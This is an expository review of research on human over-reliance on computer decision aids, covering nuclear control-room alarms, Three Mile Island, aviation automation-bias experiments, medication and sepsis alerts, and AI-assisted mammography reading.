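# Over-reliance on computer advice in nuclear control rooms and medical diagnosis: what the studies show

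## Control rooms, clinics and the errors under study

Over-reliance on computer advice means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. People either act on bad advice or take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists began studying the problem in aircraft cockpits around 1990. The same questions now arise wherever people use decision aids, which are computer systems that alert, diagnose or recommend but leave the final decision to a person. In nuclear control rooms and hospitals, these aids are right most of the time, but a rare mistake that nobody catches can be fatal.

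Medicine supplies most of the direct evidence. Researchers can take several hundred old scans with known outcomes, ask radiologists to read them with and without a program, and count the errors. Reactor researchers have no comparable archive because serious faults are rare. They have to run experiments with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator (a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant), but there are few such operators, and both they and the simulator are in heavy demand for training. Studies of reactor crews therefore tend to be small, and some of the reasoning about these crews draws on evidence from aviation and medicine.

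### The reactor control room

Crews working in rotating shifts run a power reactor day and night. Staffing varies by country and plant, but a typical American crew has a shift manager, a supervisor who reads the procedures aloud and directs the work, and two reactor operators at the panels, one mainly for the reactor and one for the turbine and its water supply. An engineer called the shift technical advisor monitors the overall state of the plant but doesn't operate the controls. Field operators elsewhere on the site open valves by hand and report back.

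The crew cannot see the reactor, so they monitor it through indicators of pressure, temperature, water level, flow and neutron power. Several independent instruments measure each important quantity so that an operator can compare their readings. When a value crosses a set limit, an alarm sounds and a labelled tile or a line on a screen lights up. The operator acknowledges the alarm and turns to a written alarm response, which lists likely causes and the instruments to check. In a large disturbance, so many alarms can arrive at once that they stop being informative. Some limits are so important that the protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when the plant crosses them, without waiting for an operator.

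Older emergency procedures required the crew to identify the type of accident first. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry moved to procedures based on symptoms, such as falling pressure, that crews could use to keep the core cool whatever the cause. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve had stuck open, but a panel light showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. For more than two hours, the operators believed the valve was shut, although high temperatures in the pipe behind it suggested it was open. The light was not a decision aid, but the operators' mistake was similar to the errors described below.

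An operator support system is software that detects, diagnoses or predicts plant faults for control-room staff without acting on the plant. It typically compares live readings with the values a model predicts for a healthy plant. If they differ by more than normal instrument noise, the software shows a warning, a probable cause, or a forecast such as the time left before a tank runs dry. It improves on conventional alarms mainly for slow faults. A small leak may lower a fluid level for an hour before it reaches any alarm limit, and a model can detect the trend much sooner. The crew must then decide how much weight to give the software's output relative to the instruments and the procedure.

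### The clinic and the reading room

A clinician starts from a complaint, asks questions, examines the patient and draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Test results make each condition more or less likely until one is likely enough to treat. Computer advice can enter at any point. An electrocardiograph prints an interpretation above the heart trace before a doctor has looked at the trace. A records system raises an alert for possible sepsis. Newer systems built on large language models take case notes and return a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. Advice that arrives before the clinician has formed a view can shape which questions the clinician asks next.

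Radiologists and other image readers have a narrower task. In breast screening, the reader looks at two X-ray views of each breast, compares them with earlier images, and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Fewer than ten women in a thousand typically have cancer in a given round, so most of the images the reader sees are normal. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on these images. Designers intended early versions as a second look, so the reader searched the image alone before switching on the marks. Newer AI products may show a risk score from the start, outline and name a finding, or sort examinations by urgency before anyone opens them.

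Errors tend to come to light sooner in a control room than in radiology. A control-room crew watches one plant together, and if its diagnosis is wrong, the instruments continue to show signs of the problem, such as falling pressure. A radiologist usually decides alone, moves to the next case within minutes, and may learn of a missed cancer a year or more later, if at all. Radiologists can therefore continue to rely too much on a computer aid with little to correct them. A control-room crew may catch its mistake in time, provided someone is looking at the right instrument.

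### Names for the errors

Researchers use several overlapping terms. The examples below are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Term | Meaning | In a control room | In a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it | Leak-detection software shows no warning, and the operator overlooks a slowly falling tank level | CAD leaves a tumour unmarked, and the reader passes a mammogram she would have questioned on her own |
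| Commission error | Following wrong advice although contrary evidence was available | Software names a healthy pump as failed, and the crew stop it despite normal flow readings | The printed interpretation reports an irregular heart rhythm, and the doctor prescribes for it although the trace is regular |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its reliability justifies | After months without a mismatch, operators stop comparing the software's values with the panel instruments | A reader looks closely at the marked places and skims the rest of the scan |
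| Automation bias | Giving a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants | Two instruments contradict the software, and the supervisor presumes that both instruments are faulty | A doctor's examination points to heart failure, and she drops the idea because the program ranks pneumonia first |
| Over-reliance | Accepting an aid's output when it is wrong | The crew plan around a forecast that gives them twice the time they have | A dermatologist accepts "benign" for a melanoma |
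| Under-reliance | Rejecting an aid's output when it is right | After a run of false warnings, an operator dismisses a true one about a bearing | A reader waves away a correct mark because most marks turn out to be harmless |

Experimenters can count omission and commission errors, but automation bias is a tendency behind them, and one wrong decision does not establish it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, make contradicting evidence part of the concept, so a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. They also separate a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user sees it and follows the machine anyway. A prompt to look at the instruments might correct the weak form, but it would do little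 for a supervisor who has looked and decided that the instruments are broken.

Jovchevski and colleagues would exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload, since a person with no time to verify has not been negligent. This exclusion suits a discussion of blame, but a hospital or plant that used it to estimate how often its staff will follow a wrong recommendation would leave out some of the conditions that matter most.

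Complacency is hard to define because the definition needs a standard for how much checking is enough. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, pointed out that an operator with many instruments to watch will miss some failures even with an ideal checking schedule, so a missed failure alone does not prove complacency. To show complacency, an experimenter has to record where people looked, or which data they opened, and compare that with how much checking the aid's reliability called for.

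### Origins in aviation

Much of this vocabulary comes from work at or with NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where researchers were testing electronic replacements for the pilot's paper checklist. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic designs with a paper checklist. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand, while the other sensed completed items and ticked them off automatically. Twelve crews from one airline flew a simulated four-leg trip, and the results showed signs of a drawback in a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring.

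Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which the automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so, even though cockpit indications contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The gap is large, but airline simulator studies can involve only a handful of crews. If the sample was about as small as Degani and Palmer's twelve, the result is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

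Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a later simulation in which pilots flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

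None of this settled whether the aid had made people less watchful or whether they would have missed the same events anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this with a simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with a computer aid, used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight trials of just over eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button, for instance when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Participants with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

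The aided group missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while the unaided group, which saw the same events on the same screen, missed 0.18 (3%). (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but its own mean implies 59%.) Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. That figure is a share of opportunities, not of participants; one participant resisted all six directives, and 23% followed every one.

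The aid still helped overall. Participants with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Skitka also gives the scores for the 88 events on which the aid worked properly, which were 83.03 with it and 71.85 without. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 5.64 and 11.83 for the 12 events on which it failed. Participants with the aid therefore got about eleven more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. At those rates, and if people's habits stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which is reasonable for button presses in a laboratory but clearly wrong for an engine fire or a tumour.

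The participants were students who had done two short practice runs and had nothing at stake, so the 41% and the 65% are not good estimates for licensed operators or consultants. The comparison between the two groups does apply to them. Both groups faced identical events, so the difference on the events the aid did not flag comes from the aid.

### How attention links complacency and bias

Research on complacency and automation bias developed separately. In most complacency studies, participants supervised an automatic system while doing another task. Automation-bias researchers gave participants a decision aid and observed how they used its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention connects them.

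Their account, in outline, is that people have limited attention and several tasks competing for it. When an automated system handles one task and is usually right, people shift their attention to the others and check the raw data (the gauges, the unmarked parts of the image) less often. If the system then fails without a warning, nobody is looking at the data, which leads to an omission error. If it gives a wrong recommendation, the person may check only some of the evidence before following it, which is a commission error. Attention can also fail when people call up the contradicting reading and look at it but do not take in what it means.

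The process reinforces itself because a skipped check usually has no consequence. The person then skips more of them, and each uneventful shift or normal scan confirms the habit. An obvious failure of the automation brings checking back, at least for a time. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, the strength of the whole effect depends on properties of the system, such as its reliability and how consistent that reliability is; the person's traits and attitudes; and the situation, above all the workload. The account predicts that users of a very reliable aid will be the least prepared for its rare mistakes. It also predicts more trouble from aids that recommend a specific action than from those that only organise information, since a recommendation leaves the user less thinking to do.

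Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures of an automated monitor poorly when its reliability had been constant and they had other tasks to do. They detected the failures well when monitoring was their only task. This pattern fits divided attention better than gullibility.

The role of trust is less clear. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both phenomena to too much trust, so Jovchevski and colleagues class this view as "overtrust". They contrast it with Mosier and Skitka's view that people use the machine's cue as a shortcut to save mental effort. Skitka's data don't fit a simple overtrust explanation well. The aided students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, yet they still missed two in five of the events that it failed to announce. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine had also professed more caution than they showed. People's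 reported trust seems to be a poor guide to how they divide their attention.

Skitka's study still found some correlation between students' beliefs about the aid and their errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it failed more often made fewer, although the report's own summary gives the second relation backwards. The correlations cannot show whether the beliefs led to the errors, because the study had 39 people and they filled in the questionnaire afterwards.

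Medicine raises a different difficulty for the attention account, because Lyell and Coiera (2017), in a review that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation bias in single tasks such as reading a scan or a heart trace, where nothing else competes for attention. The account can still apply, since a large image with one suspicious corner forces a reader to choose where to look. But it then needs support from eye-tracking or a similar record, because a long task list can no longer explain the bias.

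### How the studies measure over-reliance

Aids fail too rarely for researchers to wait for real errors, so most experiments use planted errors, which are wrong outputs inserted to see whether users catch them. Experimenters need enough planted errors to keep chance from dominating the result, but if there are many, participants notice that the aid is poor and begin to check everything, which they might never do at work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, probably more often than a plant or hospital would tolerate in a warning system. Similarly, laboratory sets of mammograms usually contain far more cancers than a screening clinic sees, and readers who expect cancers search differently.

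The medical studies often report sensitivity, the share of true problems that are detected, and specificity, the share of normal cases correctly called normal. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and eight have cancer. A reader who recalls six of the eight, along with 50 of the 992 healthy women, has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. Overall accuracy would be useless here, because a reader who called every image normal would score 99.2%. An aid can also raise one measure while lowering the other, for example when its marks lead readers to find more cancers but also recall more healthy women. To measure over-reliance, studies also need to separate cases where the aid was right from cases where it was wrong, because average performance can improve even if performance falls sharply when the aid is wrong.

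Researchers can compare performance with and without the aid in several ways. They can assign different people to each condition, as in Skitka's experiment, but this requires large groups because people differ in skill. They can also test the same people in both conditions, with weeks between sessions so that they forget the cases. A third design asks each person for an answer, shows the advice, and asks again. The experimenter can then count how many right answers were changed to wrong, which is the most direct measure of harm from advice, and compare that with how many wrong answers were changed to right. Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right alone and, after seeing the advice, corrects 12 errors but abandons 5 correct answers. The score rises to 87, but reporting only that rise would hide the 5 cases in which the doctor gave up a correct answer.

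Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the advice creates two problems. People change some answers on a second look even without advice, so the study needs a comparison group that reconsiders without it. Asking first also makes everyone examine the evidence before the advice appears, which removes the neglect that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. A low count of right answers changed to wrong ones in such a study is therefore weak evidence about a clinic where the computer's reading is on the screen from the start.

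Researchers need a comparison with unaided users to determine how many errors an aid causes. In the engine-fire study by Mosier and colleagues, 75% of pilots made the mistake with the automated checklist, but 25% made it with the traditional one, which leaves about 50 percentage points attributable to the automation. Similarly, when a radiologist misses a tumour that CAD left unmarked, CAD may not be the cause. Some tumours are so faint that most readers would miss them with any equipment, and software tends to miss faint ones too. A study of aided users alone also cannot show which faults they caught only because the aid pointed to them, so it cannot show whether staff at a plant or hospital would do better with the aid switched off.

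## Alarms that sound too often or not at all

An alarm is the simplest decision aid in either workplace. It signals that something needs attention, and while it is silent, people tend to assume that nothing does. But an alarm can sound needlessly or fail to sound when it should.

### From measurement to response

A circuit or computer compares a sensor's reading with a fixed limit, called the setpoint, and sounds an alarm when the reading crosses it. Someone then has to notice the alarm, decide whether it is real and act on it. Any of these steps can go wrong. A sensor can fail, or an operator can miss one alarm among fifty others or mistake a true alarm for a false one.

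How often an alarm sounds depends largely on where engineers put the setpoint. A setpoint close to the normal value gives early warning, but harmless fluctuations also set off the alarm. Moving it further away stops these false alarms, but a real fault then has longer to develop before the alarm sounds, and a small fault may never trigger it.

*The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, treats the alarm and the operator as two detectors in a row, each needing a certain amount of evidence before reporting a fault. Engineers may set the alarm to catch every disturbance, but operators who hear many false alarms lose confidence in it and want more evidence before they believe the next one. The most sensitive alarm setting is therefore not always the best one for the alarm and operator together.

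### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm is usually wrong if the fault it detects is rare. The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers:

share of alarms that are true = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of checks in which a fault is present, s is the sensitivity, and f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the proportion of normal checks that set off the alarm (one minus the specificity). Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, the alarm detects 95% of faults, and it goes off in 2% of normal checks. Over 100,000 checks, the results would be:

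| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are true, or about 4.5%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase this share only to 4.8%, because nearly all the alarms come from the large number of normal checks. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms true.

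This arithmetic explains why operators look for confirmation before they act. Suppose they check each alarm against a second instrument that has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so about 69% of the confirmed alarms would be true. However, operators would dismiss about five real faults that the first instrument had detected. If both instruments share a power supply or a sensor line, their mistakes are not independent and the second reading adds much less information.

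### Responding to the sound and resting on the silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means turning to other work while it is silent. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, so that people respond late or not at all. Missed faults should mainly weaken reliance, because people who have seen the alarm fail go back to checking the instruments themselves.

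In the worked example, about 95 in 100 alarms are false, while a fault is present only about once in every 20,000 times that no alarm sounds. Ignoring an alarm and trusting a silence will therefore both be right nearly every time. Trust in silence is harder to correct, because a false alarm becomes obvious within minutes but nothing alerts the operator to a missed fault. Five of the 100 faults in the example will be found only if someone checks the instruments unprompted. Some training programmes therefore deliberately expose operators to missed alarms.

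False alarms may do more harm than this simple division suggests. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 undergraduates performed a tracking task while an imperfect aid monitored a second system. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. It reduced both compliance and reliance, while the aid prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. The participants were students with little at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a licensed crew. It does suggest that engineers cannot assume extra false alarms are harmless when they accept them to reduce misses.

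### Three Mile Island

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators trusted an indicator too much and had a set of alarms they could not use. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, describes what happened in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979).

On 28 March, the plant's normal supply of water to the steam generators stopped, and the turbine and reactor shut down automatically. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Two panel lights indicated that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

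Meanwhile, rising pressure had opened the relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the panel light showed only the command to close. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. They attributed the high temperature in the pipe behind the valve to a leak that had existed before the accident.

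The plant's emergency cooling system then came on automatically. The reactor was losing water, but the water level in the pressuriser was high, which made the operators fear that the whole system was filling with water. They had learned to keep that level within limits, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods. According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the flow alone, even with the relief valve open.

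The alarms gave the operators at Three Mile Island little help. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the Kemeny Commission found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell behind events and at one point jammed. A single button silenced every tone and stopped every flashing light, so an operator who silenced the noise also lost the flashing that distinguished new alarms from old ones. The problem predated the accident. A shift supervisor told the commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in that control room.

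The operators showed over-reliance when they believed the light indicating that the relief valve had closed, even though other instruments contradicted it. They failed to pick out the important alarms because they were overloaded and had no practical way to sort them, not because they trusted the alarms too much. Overload probably made the first error harder to correct, because comparing instruments takes time and attention. But a rush of alarms in the first few minutes does not explain well why their belief about the valve lasted more than two hours.

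The most damaging error, cutting the emergency flow, fits neither category well. The water-level reading was correct, but the operators had not been trained for a leak in which the level rose while the system lost water. They could see the pressure and temperature, but, as the Kemeny Commission noted, nothing in the control room directly indicated that the combination meant the cooling water was turning to steam.

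Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same supplier, had made a similar mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they too interfered with the emergency cooling. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the crew stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the supplier warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but no new instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

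Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues examined the control room for a separate NRC inquiry in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance at Three Mile Island* (1980). They built a full-scale model of the panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions in the first 150 minutes of the accident. The alarm tiles had no colour coding or order of priority. A short operator standing at the front could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had themselves made 800 changes to the labels. Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the equipment, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. Their inspection shows convincingly that the room was badly designed, but an inspection after the event cannot determine how much each defect contributed.

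The accident led American regulators to require a simulator at each plant and make operators practise abnormal events on it (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2023, *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory in nuclear power research*). Engineers also began trying to reduce the number of alarms.

### Experiments on filtering and display

Software can remove alarms that report only a normal change of status or belong to a system that is switched off. It can also remove alarms that add nothing to an earlier alarm, such as the low-flow alarm that follows when a pump stops. This reduces overload, but if the software removes an alarm the crew need, they may miss a fault that the older system would have signalled.

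The early experiments, which the NRC study reviews, gave mixed results. Marshall (1982) found that filtering helped students identify some faults from static displays. Baker and colleagues (1985) tested seven two-person crews in 12 simulated scenarios. The filter removed about half the alarms but had little effect on performance. With or without it, crews detected 81% of events that occurred early in a scenario but only 51% of those that occurred late, when many alarms were already active. One condition changed both the filter and the display, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

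Fujita (1988) had more success with a system that sorted alarms by colour, using red for faults that needed action, yellow for caution and green for status. Nine crews of three experienced operators used it. They identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary system, but in three of four scenarios they found a second fault sooner. Fujita concluded that the sorting had made crews less fixated on the first problem. Fink and colleagues (1992) tested a screen that suppressed the usual alarms of a reactor shutdown with 15 licensed operators. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms when they used it. One operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

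Most of these experiments compared whole alarm systems that differed in several ways at once. The NRC study tried to separate the effects. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in a full simulator at Halden, Norway, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. Their control-room experience averaged about ten years. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

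- **Display.** One version showed about 1,400 alarms as tiles in fixed positions. Another combined a smaller set of tiles with a list of messages, and a third placed important alarms on diagrams of the plant.
- **Filtering.** The software removed nothing, or removed nuisance alarms and left about 50% of the original number, or removed redundant alarms as well and left about 25%.
- **Access.** Filtered alarms either disappeared from view until an operator asked for them, or moved to a separate low-priority list.

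The researchers chose eight combinations of these features. Each crew worked through one simple and one complex scenario with each combination, for 16 trials per crew and 96 in total. The scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included small leaks, a ruptured steam-generator tube and a turbine running too fast. The researchers scored the state of the plant and the crew's actions against what experts considered ideal. They also froze the simulator three times in each scenario to test situation awareness and ask about workload.

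Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The alarm system made no significant difference to the state of the plant and had only modest effects on the other measures. Most of these effects depended on how complex the scenario was. Some may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many statistical tests and used a fairly lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1).

Ten of the 12 operators nevertheless liked the heaviest filtering best, and all 12 ranked no filtering last. Eight preferred the mixture of tiles and messages. Ten wanted the filtered alarms hidden but available on request, partly because they feared that a second list would distract them or that someone would read the wrong one. When there were many alarms, many operators stopped using the message list and used the tiles instead.

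The researchers thought the effects were small because all the designs were good and the crews could fall back on other displays. They considered and rejected three possible flaws in the experiment (confounded conditions, unsuitable scenarios and poor measures). But with only six crews, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The findings also apply best to modern, screen-based control rooms. In older rooms with fewer sources of information, crews may depend more on the alarms.

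The more serious limitation for studying over-reliance is that the operators identified no important information that the filter had removed in any of the 16 scenarios. The experiment therefore tested whether filtering relieves overload, but not what a crew would do if the filter hid an alarm they needed. One operator said he preferred maximum filtering only on the assumption that its logic was 100% correct, and others worried that the heaviest filtering might remove something important. The operators also explained that after a shutdown they use many routine alarms to confirm that each step has happened, so the absence of an expected alarm can be a warning. Some systems therefore raise an alarm when an expected event does not occur, and others go further and diagnose the fault behind a pattern of alarms.

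Researchers for the NRC also observed crews in training simulations after a plant had adopted a new alarm system, computerised procedures and new plant displays. Workload fell and the crews received the systems well, but the plant introduced all three at once, so it is unclear whether the alarm system contributed to the improvement.

How many alarms a person can handle is also uncertain. Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which students performed almost equally well at rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, although an industry guideline had called ten "very likely to be unacceptable". Their performance dropped significantly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority improved performance by about 40%. Even 20 alarms in ten minutes is far fewer than the 100 or more that went off within minutes at Three Mile Island.

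### Medication alerts

Hospitals produce so many alerts that researchers can study them without a simulator. When a doctor orders a drug, the records system checks the order against the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. If the order matches one of the system's rules, an alert appears, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

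Doctors can override most alerts without ignoring good advice. If 95% of alerts are false, a doctor who judged every one correctly would override 95% of them. To identify under-reliance, reviewers have to check the patients' records and judge which overrides were justified.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but this share varied widely by type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of kidney-related warnings, yet the reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Clinicians seem to have dismissed useful warnings about as readily as useless ones. This is what one would expect if frequent false alerts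 had taught them to dismiss alerts in general, but the figures cannot rule out other reasons, such as kidney warnings being harder to act on.

### Sepsis warnings

Hospitals have good reason to want warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment matters. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that repeatedly calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the data in their record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 (about 7%) involved sepsis.

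At the alert threshold in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That share is higher than in the worked example only because sepsis in hospital is far more common than 1 in 1,000. The model also added little to what doctors had noticed themselves, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

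The absence of an alert was even less informative. Of the 31,484 stays the model did not flag, 1,709 (5.4%) involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a nurse had almost no reason to relax when no alert appeared. The study compared scores with records and did not measure how staff behaved, so it shows how much harm could come from trusting a lack of alerts but not how often staff did so.

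*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Michigan, tested the Epic model on about 77,000 patients. It measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection in the blood). Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from scores produced after clinicians had begun to suspect an infection. Staff who see a high score at that point may take it as independent confirmation when it partly reflects their own actions.

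Sepsis alerts can be useful, even though one hospital's model performed poorly. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger test, of an alert that used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The researchers switched it on in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, in random order, and compared about 60,000 patients treated before and after the switch. The alert went off for roughly one patient in seven. After adjustment, patients on wards with the alert had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

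Most of those alerts probably concerned patients who did not have sepsis, but examining a patient unnecessarily does little harm compared with missing a fatal infection. A nuclear plant would need to be careful in applying the same reasoning, because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and puts the reactor through a transient. The trial's death rates also include any patients whom staff overlooked because no alert had sounded, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit of the alerts.

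## Missed findings when the aid marks nothing

Researchers can study missed findings more closely in breast screening than in sepsis care, where hospital records don't show how carefully anyone looked at a patient when no alert appeared. They can track a reader's eyes across a mammogram on which the software left a cancer unmarked, and see whether the reader recalls the patient for more tests. A fault-detection display that shows no alert might similarly draw an operator's eyes away from the panel instruments, but the figures below all come from breast screening and don't apply directly to reactor crews.

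### Search failure and dismissal

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer either because her eyes never settle on it (a search failure) or because she looks at it and decides it is harmless (a dismissal).

A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a finding in two ways. She may be reassured by the unmarked image, search less of the breast and move on sooner. Or she may search all of it, notice a faint shadow she is unsure about, and dismiss it because the aid didn't mark it. Marks in the wrong place can also do harm by drawing her eyes to healthy tissue. An aid that suggests a wrong category for the whole mammogram is different because it gives the reader an answer to accept.

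Search failures and dismissals need different remedies, as do the weak and strong forms of automation bias. Making readers finish their own search before the aid shows any marks should prevent search failures but not dismissals.

### Ten readers and an eye tracker

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI program made by Lunit.

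The program outlined any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. Of the 40 cancers in the set, it marked 26 and missed 14. It also wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

The AI missed 14 cancers. Readers found a median of 71% of these (ten cancers) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

Taib and colleagues first presented the study as a meeting abstract. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which calls the study a pilot.

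Ten readers are enough to show the direction of the effect. The statistical test compared each reader's two scores, and the lowest p-value it can give with ten readers is about 0.002, which requires all ten to change in the same direction. AuntMinnie reports p = 0.002, so apparently every reader found fewer of these cancers with the AI. But ten readers and 14 cancers are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, or to show whether it differs between novices and experts. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study used one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

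Another weakness is that everyone read without the AI first, so any other change between the sessions, such as greater haste or caution, would look like an effect of the AI. A second group that read twice without the AI would have revealed such a change.

The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the gaze settles on one place. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The abstract and Hall report this change for the normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

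Taib and colleagues interpret the gaze results as reduced search effort. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* claims too much by also treating them as an explanation of the missed cancers. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is about 11 fixations instead of 12, yet the readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without the aid. The fixation rates also appear to cover the whole image, so they don't show whether the readers looked at the tumour.

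The normal cases suggest another explanation. Among healthy women whose images the AI marked, the readers wrongly recalled about 79% when reading without the AI and 61% when they could see its marks. In one example from AuntMinnie, the program marked three places on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone.

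Looking at less of the image does little harm when the software has marked the right place. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an earlier paper in *Radiology*, reported an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), they read 150 mammograms and spent longer on the lesions with AI (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and less time on the rest of the breast. Their sensitivity was 87.2% with AI and 81.7% without, which was not a significant difference.

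### Experiments with older CAD

Researchers found similar results with older software more than twenty years ago. The R2 ImageChecker analysed digitised X-ray films and placed about two marks on each case, most of them false. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without the software, and their average sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly.

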